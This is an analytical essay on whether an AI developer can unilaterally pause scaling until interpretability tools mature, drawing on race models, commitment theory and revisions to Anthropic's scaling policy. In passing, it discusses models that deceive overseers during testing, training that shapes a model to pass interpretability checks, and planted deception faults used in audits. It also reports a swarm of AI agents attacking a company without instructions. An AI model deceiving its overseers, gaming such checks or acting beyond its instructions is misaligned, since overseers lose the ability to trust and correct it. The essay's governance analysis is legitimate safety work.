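# Can one AI developer hold back scaling until interpretability catches up while its rivals do not?

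## What an interpretability condition on scaling is, and why rivals matter

Developers of large AI models make them more capable mainly by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, more data and better methods. The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and its mechanistic branch traces the computations themselves. Interpretability has lagged well behind scaling, so engineers can build a very capable model long before anyone can explain how it arrives at its answers.

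An interpretability condition on scaling is a developer's rule that it will not scale past a stated point until its interpretability tools meet a stated standard. The rule is unilateral if the developer adopts it regardless of what other developers do. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so whether it can keep the rule, and whether anyone is safer if it does, depends on those rivals as well as on interpretability research.

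### What such a rule would look like

Similar rules already exist for other dangers. The worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a model whose advice could help someone produce and release a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until the developer can meet these conditions, it should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that a good policy of this kind should include limits (the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe),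 protections, evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs, and a response (being prepared to pause if the protections fall short).

The following clause is invented. It keeps that structure and makes interpretability the thing that has to be good enough:

> The Company will not begin pretraining any model with more than four times the computing power it used for its most capable current model until an outside assessor confirms that it has passed this test. One team plants hidden faults, such as a tendency to deceive, in copies of the current model. A second team, which is not told what the faults are, must find at least nine in ten of them with the Company's interpretability tools. If the second team falls short, the Company will hold every larger training run until a later team succeeds.

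The fourfold step and the pass mark are arbitrary, and a real drafter would struggle to defend any particular figure. Computing power is easy to measure, but a company could make its models more capable through better data and methods without reaching the computing threshold. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise naturally in training.

As written, the clause is unilateral. Adding "unless a competitor begins a run of that size" would give it an escape clause, a provision that lets the company relax its own condition, here in response to competitors. Adding "so long as companies B and C verifiably observe the same rule" instead would make it a reciprocal commitment. Under all three versions, the company could still delete the whole paragraph next year. The clause would be a credible commitment only if others could expect the company to keep it because breaking it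 would leave the company worse off.

### Why a developer would want to look inside

Developers mostly judge a model by giving it questions and tasks and grading its responses. *The limits of black-box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes these "black-box" tests, which cover only inputs and outputs, from tests that look inside the model, and describes the black-box kind as the easiest to implement and by far the most common. Black-box tests work well enough for many purposes. For example, if a model can write working malware, a competent tester will usually find out.

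Deception is harder to test for, because a model that had learned to mislead its overseers would also give reassuring answers during the test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei likened such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The way he answers might be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his essay remains the clearest statement of why a developer might want to wait for interpretability.

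As a remedy, Amodei proposes using interpretability like a test set for alignment, the effort to make a model's aims match its makers' intentions. Engineers keep the examples in a test set out of training, so that a good score reflects ability and not memory. Training may reward a model for appearing aligned, and may produce only that appearance. Inspecting the model's internals gives an independent check if the inspection played no part in training.

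The independence is easy to lose, though. Amodei warns developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results, because that destroys the signal. He also warns them against consulting the results too often during a single production run, since each round of checking and correcting lets the test influence the training a little. The second warning matters for any rule like the invented clause. Suppose the company inspects its model, finds a fault, retrains, and inspects again until nothing turns up. The clean result might mean the model is sound, or that training has shaped it to pass. A company losing ground to competitors has a strong incentive to repeat this cycle quickly, so a serious condition would need to limit the number of attempts as well as set the pass mark.

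### The race as Amodei described it

In 2025, Amodei wrote optimistically about interpretability research. Most single neurons in a language model respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Researchers had learned to use sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts, called features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

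Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, the chains in which one feature triggers another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. In a separate exercise, one Anthropic team planted an alignment fault in a model and several others tried to diagnose it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some made productive use of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but it does not show how well the teams would have done without the tools.

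The goal is what Amodei calls an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. In April 2025 he said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He describes this as a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and on his own dates interpretability would lose by three to nine years.

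He offered two ways of narrowing the gap. The first was Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", which is less demanding than the full scan and has a much earlier date. The second was to gain time through export controls on advanced chips. He argued that these could give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to put interpretability on a firmer footing before going on to truly powerful AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, recorded after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he had suggested as an example that perhaps six months of a two-year lead could go to safety.

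Six months, or even the whole two years, does not cover a gap of three to nine years. The proposal works only if the 2027 goal is roughly on schedule, or if a partial scan is very useful. Amodei relies on the second possibility, saying that the race is not all-or-nothing and that every advance improves the odds.

The lead in this argument belongs to a group of countries, and Amodei was not proposing that Anthropic stop while OpenAI and Google carried on. He addressed that case in footnote 11, where he said he was "quite skeptical" that any slowdown to address risk was possible, even among companies within democratic countries, given the economic value of AI. He added that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", but that no such evidence existed yet and interpretability was its likeliest source. A developer would therefore have to pause to get the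 findings that would justify pausing.

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei had changed his position somewhat. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He attributed the change to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Neither piece of evidence came from interpretability research, the source he had predicted. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly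 because authoritarian states might then build it first.

He has a commercial interest in these questions. His company sells the models that a slowdown would delay, competes with the Chinese firms that export controls hold back, and planned in 2025 to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. His interest is no reason to dismiss the argument, but his opinion of what is feasible for a company like his own is not neutral.

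### Two companies and two kinds of risk

A simple example shows why rivals change the calculation. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses a simple model of two countries racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in this piece. The same model can be applied to two companies, A and B. A believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if B does, and 10% if neither rushes. A thinks B winning is riskier because it trusts its own precautions more. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

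Absolute risk is all the risk that a developer's models pose. For A it is 50%, whatever B does. Marginal risk is what A's models add to the risk that others already pose, so it depends on B. If B is racing anyway, A lowers the danger from 60% to 50% by racing and winning. Its marginal risk is then minus 10 percentage points, and A can describe its racing as a contribution to safety. If B is holding back, A raises the danger from 10% to 50% by racing and winning, so its marginal risk is 40 points.

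B makes the same calculation about A. Each company races because it expects the other to, so they face a risk of 50% or more when they could have faced 10%. This is a collective action problem because the outcome is bad for both and neither can fix it alone. If A adopts an interpretability condition and B does not, then by A's own figures waiting makes things worse.

That conclusion depends heavily on A's belief that it is the safer of the two. Both companies can believe this, but at least one of them must be wrong. If the chance of extinction were 60% whichever company won, A's marginal risk would be zero, and its only remaining reason to race would be to win. Carlsmith also points out that A and B may not fail in all the same cases, so a second racer can add to the danger from the first. A may then reduce the risk by stopping even though B continues.

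Companies do reason in marginal terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risk, looks absolute except for a clause that, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI, allows conditional adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

How much a developer loses by waiting alone also depends on its lead, the time a rival would need to match its present capability. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it does fall behind. Burning a lead is a fairly small sacrifice, but it gains the company only as much time as the lead contains, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Dropping out is a much larger sacrifice. Carlsmith gives several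 reasons why a company might do it anyway, including a refusal to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else would, and the hope of slightly easing the pressure on others. A company that adopts an interpretability condition with no end date begins by burning its lead and drops out of the race if the lead runs out before the condition is met. The company cannot know in advance when the research will be good enough for it to resume scaling.

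According to a July 2026 public statement on pacing the frontier, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

### What stands in for the missing case

No frontier developer appears to have adopted a binding condition that rests on interpretability alone. In 2025, even Amodei thought it too early for governments to require scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He predicted that such scans would probably become a key part of testing models at AI Safety Level 4, an upper tier of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company first issued the RSP, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023.

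Interpretability has since been one item among several in Anthropic's plans. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists it with operational excellence, alignment, and testing and evaluation as work Amodei would use the time gained to do. When Anthropic has actually slowed, its reasons have also been broader than interpretability. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying a training run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards and alignment, and no particular result in interpretability would end the delay. In a list reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the activist Nathan Calvin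 complains that the third version of the RSP abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

Evidence about whether a lone developer can wait therefore has to come largely from these broader safety conditions, which are probably easier to keep. A company can provide adequate safeguards in several ways, such as tighter security, better filters or a narrower release, but it can understand its model only through a discovery that no manager can schedule. If competition leads developers to abandon the broader conditions, they would very likely have even more trouble keeping an interpretability condition, but keeping the broader ones is only weak evidence that they would keep that one too.

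## What game-theoretic models say about waiting alone

In the example of companies A and B, A assumed that B would keep racing. A real rival might slow down once A stops competing as hard, or speed up to take advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to work out which response to expect. The models below treat safety as a general quantity that improves when developers go slower. None includes interpretability specifically, so waiting for it is only one case of the delay they describe.

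### A race in which precautions cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be so powerful that coming first matters a great deal. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the maximum capability is high, capability largely decides the race, but if it is low, a team can win by taking fewer precautions.

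Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 4, and one takes full precautions while the other takes none. The careful team gives up 1 point of its score, so it wins only if its capability is more than 1 above its rival's. The possible pairs of capabilities fill a square with an area of 16, and the careful team wins in a triangle with an area of 4.5, or about 28% of the time. There is no disaster when it wins, and disaster is certain when it loses, so its caution cuts the chance of disaster from 100% to about 72%.

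If the maximum is 1, neither team can lead by more than 1, so the careful team never wins and its caution changes nothing.

A team's caution helps only when its lead is larger than the ground it loses by being cautious. An interpretability condition would delay a developer by months or years. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, as guessed in CA23, and good enough tools are years away, as Amodei's dates implied, then a lone developer that waits is much closer to the example with a maximum of 1. In that example, the careful team's best choice against a reckless rival is to compromise on a precaution level of one third. It then wins about 22% of the time and builds a safe AI about 7% of the time, which is low but better than never. An interpretability condition with a pass mark does not allow this kind of compromise, because a developer that falls short of the standard does not scale at all.

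A rival with no precautions at all is a pessimistic assumption. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the Nash equilibrium, in which each team makes its best response to the others. The result depends on how much the teams mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It runs from 0 (a team does not care who builds a safe AI) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win and a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These two effects balance when the precaution level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1.

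Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing enmity always lowers it. But when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk too. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, the risk is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

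In this model, more information about capabilities generally increases the danger. When every team knows every capability, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a precaution level of 0.1, which gives a 90% risk of disaster.

Real developers can revise their precautions, and they don't know exactly how much safety those precautions provide. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely, and that entering a market late can be more profitable than entering it first. If so, a company that loses one round because it waited can come back in the next, and waiting hurts it less than the model predicts.

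### When a lone promise helps and when it backfires

Whether waiting alone helps depends on how the rival ranks the possible outcomes. The two tables below give invented scores for A and B, with A's score first and higher scores better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second is an assurance game, which economists also call a stag hunt.

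| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose A commits to hold back scaling until interpretability catches up, whatever B does, and B fully believes it. B can score 3 by waiting or 4 by racing, so it races. A keeps its commitment and scores 0, when it would have scored 1 by racing too.

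In the assurance game, B scores 4 by waiting alongside A and only 3 by racing, so it waits. Without A's promise, both might have raced, because racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. A's conditional promise helps here because it removes B's reason to fear waiting alone.

Waiting can be B's better choice even if B is not certain that A will wait. If B thinks A will wait with probability p, B's expected payoff is 4p from waiting and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so waiting is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 3p from waiting and 3p + 1 from racing, so racing is better for every value of p.

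Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use this kind of calculation to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the other company will cooperate;
- shared upside, a high value on cooperating together;
- low exposure, a small loss from cooperating alone;
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates;
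- shared downside, a low value on everyone defecting.

The prisoner's dilemma above depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing while a rival waits. If a customer boycott or a fine cut that payoff to 2, the game would become an assurance game, and trust above one half would again be enough to make waiting the better choice.

AI complicates the prisoner's dilemma because a catastrophe that B causes also harms A. Suppose each company loses 2 points if either or both race. Two waiting companies still score 3 each, but a company that races against a waiting one now scores 2, so B prefers to wait if A waits. If B races, however, A still does better by racing, scoring −1 instead of −2, because the shared loss occurs either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model of a race to artificial general intelligence, where the shared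 catastrophe cancels out of the competitors' decision about when to move. The cancellation depends on A's racing adding nothing to the total danger. There is reason to doubt this because, as Carlsmith points out, a second racer can fail in cases where the first does not.

A serious shared danger can make companies willing to wait together while leaving each unwilling to wait alone. Some of their leaders have made remarks that fit this pattern. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These remarks are weak evidence, since they don't commit either company to anything, and a company in a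 prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it would pause if they did.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The tables give each company a single move, but real companies can watch each other and react. Askell and colleagues note that repetition makes a prisoner's dilemma easier to solve, because a company that exploits its rival in one round can expect retaliation in the next. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round.

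The recent model closest to an interpretability condition is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A firm that pauses until the threshold catches up does roughly what an interpretability condition would require.

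The results depend on how dangerous it is to race:

- If the danger is low, both firms race. They earn more by racing together than by holding back together, so from their own point of view there is no dilemma to solve.
- If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (keeping the most capable model at the safety threshold) are both stable. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
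- If it is high, racing is no longer stable. A leader at the threshold gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the intermediate case in which the leader starts slightly ahead. If it slows down and the rival never does, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm would still refuse to slow down. Slowing down would be more profitable if the rival would start pacing once it had caught up, though the leader would have to give up its entire lead first. When safety is far below the threshold, the leader in this model races forever, which is discouraging for a developer whose interpretability tools are years short of the standard.

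Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If rivals see a firm's models only after a delay, the firm can race in the meantime and build a lead before anyone responds. When the danger is intermediate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access inside a developer, could shorten the delay.

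Their earlier *Racing to Ruin* adds trust. In that model, stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to limit the danger. If detection is slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium. If each firm also suspects strongly enough that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to let the other stop first.

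This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two concern different information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a leader with a close rival is pushed to cut corners. In the newer models, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to it. A developer that waits alone would want rivals to be able to see that it has really stopped, but it has less to gain from showing them how small its lead is.

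Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three identical labs. Each divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and reaching the most advanced AI earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, before a lab accepts it. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% per month would be enough. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which triples the figure to 0.75%. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under a common rule.

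In the model, if one lab alone cuts its research to almost nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to that same low level would lower it to 6%. By the model's formula, the risk would be about 61% if the rivals had not reacted at all, so most of the reduction comes from one lab no longer adding its third of the danger. If one lab makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each surviving lab would be worth without the prize, and they speed up if it is less.

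The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from a measurement. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though not for the same full-speed scenario. If the figure is below about 12%, no version of the prize contest makes the labs race at the speed the model assumes. How much one lab's restraint helps is therefore much less certain than the gap between acting alone and acting together.

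*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, preprint) finds that two states racing to build superintelligence are most tempted to sprint when they are nearly level. In some cases, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a calibration in which domestic limits on the leading country make it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the worldwide risk of one, because the follower keeps racing.

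Falling behind may also change how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The participants were not running companies, but if boards behave the same way, a developer that lost its lead by waiting would be under more pressure to cut corners than when it promised to wait.

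Some of these models' unrealistic assumptions make waiting look less useful than it would be, and others make it look more useful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, so any computing power a lab frees by slowing down goes to its customers. A company waiting for interpretability would probably move researchers and chips into interpretability, and might publish what it learned, which would make waiting more useful than it is in these models. But a lab in Gan's model keeps getting more computing power however slowly it goes, whereas a real one could lose investors and staff. The models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger, but frontier developers disagree, and a company that thinks the risk is small has no reason to match a rival's restraint.

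### Why others may not believe a promise to wait

The tables assumed that B believed A. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of when B should. He argued that a party can influence its rival by binding itself, but only if the rival can see that it is bound.

A promise to wait is not credible if waiting will not be the promiser's best move when the time comes. Suppose A promises in January not to scale until its interpretability tools are good enough. By December the tools have failed their test and B has released a better model. In the prisoner's dilemma, A now gets 0 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it breaks it. Having made the promise does not change those scores, so A races. B could have worked this out in January and would have planned for A to race.

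Gan reaches the same conclusion about a voluntary pledge by all three labs to slow to the common pace. Each would gain by speeding up again, so the pledge would not hold.

A reciprocal commitment does better, but it has a similar weakness. If A promises to wait only as long as B does, B chooses between waiting together for 3 points and racing together for 1, so it waits. But once B is waiting, A can get 4 by breaking the promise. In the assurance game, A has no such temptation, because it also does best by waiting if B waits. An announcement may be enough there if each side believes the other sees the game the same way.

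The usual remedy is a penalty for breaking the promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than one point would be enough. A company could pledge a large sum that it forfeits if it trains a bigger model too soon, or it could choose not to buy the chips that model would need.

Developers have mostly been making commitments that favor scaling over waiting. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. A company with these obligations could use its chips to serve customers while it waited, but it would have to earn enough from its older models to pay for the compute.

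Another remedy is for the company to delegate the decision to someone who will not share in the commercial prize, such as an outside assessor or an independent board committee. This works only if the company cannot easily replace the delegate or rewrite the delegate's instructions.

Concern for its reputation can also keep a company to its word, because it will need its customers, employees and regulators to trust it again. Askell and colleagues describe trust as building or collapsing in cycles, since each company's visible good behaviour makes the others more willing to cooperate. A series of small promises builds trust better than one big promise, because outsiders can check whether the company kept each one. Reputation has the least effect when the stakes are highest, because a company that expects the next model to decide the whole race has little reason to care what people will think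 of it afterwards.

Under outside enforcement, the company does not control the penalty. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation in two American industries. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better record than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

Even if A could credibly bind itself to waiting, B would still race in the prisoner's dilemma, and A would get 0. A company should therefore want to bind itself this way only if its rivals are likely to respond by waiting too, or if it is willing to lose the race for other reasons.

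### Who decides that the tools are good enough

All of these remedies require someone to notice that the company has broken its promise. A training run large enough to break an interpretability condition is fairly easy to detect because it uses a lot of computing power. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the interpretability tools meet the standard, and the company that wants to resume scaling knows the most about this.

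*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would need to observe to enforce various rules for slowing down. For a complete pause, the regulator would need to check that no computing power is being used to train or improve models. For a limit on risk, it would need to know the risk itself, which Gan leaves to third-party assessors. An interpretability standard is much more like the limit on risk. A developer that designs, runs and marks its own test can end the wait by making the test easier, and nobody outside will see a breach to punish.

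A reciprocal commitment could break down even if no company is dishonest. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may be overconfident about the safety of their own systems and may fail to cooperate without intending to. They add that when an agreement is vague, it may be unclear when the other companies should respond. B could not tell whether A had really passed its test or had only convinced itself that it had, and might resume scaling as a precaution.

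Not knowing how long the wait will be makes it more tempting to declare the tools ready. The paper on risk ceilings gives an example in which a lab promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the lab has 30 months in all. Safety research has to cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57, which would take at least 17.2 months even if the lab put all its computing power into it. The lab can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A developer that underestimates the wait will be most tempted to declare its tools ready when its lead is running out and they are still failing.

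An outside assessor with a pass mark fixed in advance would remove much of this discretion. But researchers are still working out what a good interpretability test would be, and a standard written today may measure the wrong thing. The developer would then have a good reason to change the test, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so for that reason or because a rival had pulled ahead.

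## Escape clauses in developers' safety policies, and whether the promises bind

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. In the first, it promised to stop if its precautions fell behind its models, except in emergencies. In the July 2026 version, it promises to stop only in situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. These promises, like the clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, concern safeguards in general, such as security against theft of model weights, filters against misuse, and evidence that a model does not pursue harmful aims. A company drafting an interpretability condition would still have to decide what to do about rivals, and these clauses are the best evidence of what it would decide.

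### From an emergency exception to a footnote about rivals

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of precautions that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. The commitment held whether or not other developers did anything similar.

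Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception. The company could envisage loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. It would do so only in consultation with governments. Being overtaken by a commercial rival would not qualify. If the policy had included an interpretability condition and OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic while it waited, Anthropic would have had to keep waiting or change the policy.

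In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote to the RSP, which stayed in the policy until February 2026. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's reasoning was that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

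The footnote brought marginal risk into the policy, but a rival that pulled ahead with equally good safeguards would not have triggered it. A clause like this becomes easier to invoke as a company's safeguards become more unusual, so an interpretability condition would have made the footnote much easier to use. If Anthropic had required itself to pass an interpretability test that no rival had adopted, every rival would have lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then have relaxed its test as soon as one of them neared the threshold and looked dangerous enough.

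Other revisions gave Anthropic more room for judgement without mentioning competitors. Its 2023 policy relied on evaluations it specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a general duty to make the case that a model was still far from the threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between tests and thresholds, since nobody could predict the right size. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before building models at the level below.

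Anthropic had a sensible reason for each revision, and better tests are worth having. But the hypothetical clause in the opening section sets a pass mark of nine planted faults in ten, which is the kind of figure these revisions removed. A company that wrote such a clause in 2026 would very likely find good technical reasons to soften it by 2028, even if no rival were close.

Anthropic has also reported some minor breaches. On its page of RSP updates (Anthropic 2026), it admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. To avoid rushed work, its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The admissions are to the company's credit and suggest that someone inside was comparing practice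 with the policy. But the longer interval shows that a company can respond to a missed deadline by extending it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic was close to a capability threshold that would have triggered a demanding requirement in its safety policy. Under the version then in force, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. This would have given Anthropic a strong reason to study its models' internals, though it could have made its case without interpretability.

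On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause whenever its own safeguards fell short. Anthropic explained that the old policy had committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whether or not other frontier developers did the same, but that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Company A reasons the same way in the two-company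 example, and in both cases the argument depends on the company making it being more careful than its rivals.

Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up its unilateral promise before any rival had put it at the disadvantage it feared. That weakens the case for the change a little, but waiting until it was losing would have looked much worse.

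Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, defended the decision in an interview with *Time*. He said he did not think it would help anyone for the company to stop training models, or that unilateral commitments made sense while competitors continued.

Before Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, he made a case for escape clauses in his Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. He suggested that a voluntary commitment could lapse if an actor not observing it came close to building more capable models. Speaking for himself, he later expected the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP to upset people who saw the policy as a way for the company to bind itself. He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

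That description fits the 2024 footnote, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2023 exception, which was about emergencies and reckless states. A critic of the rewrite accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but complained that other Anthropic employees, in conversations over several years, had never presented the RSP as depending on what other companies did. If a company's staff describe a conditional promise as firm, outsiders will rely on it as if it were.

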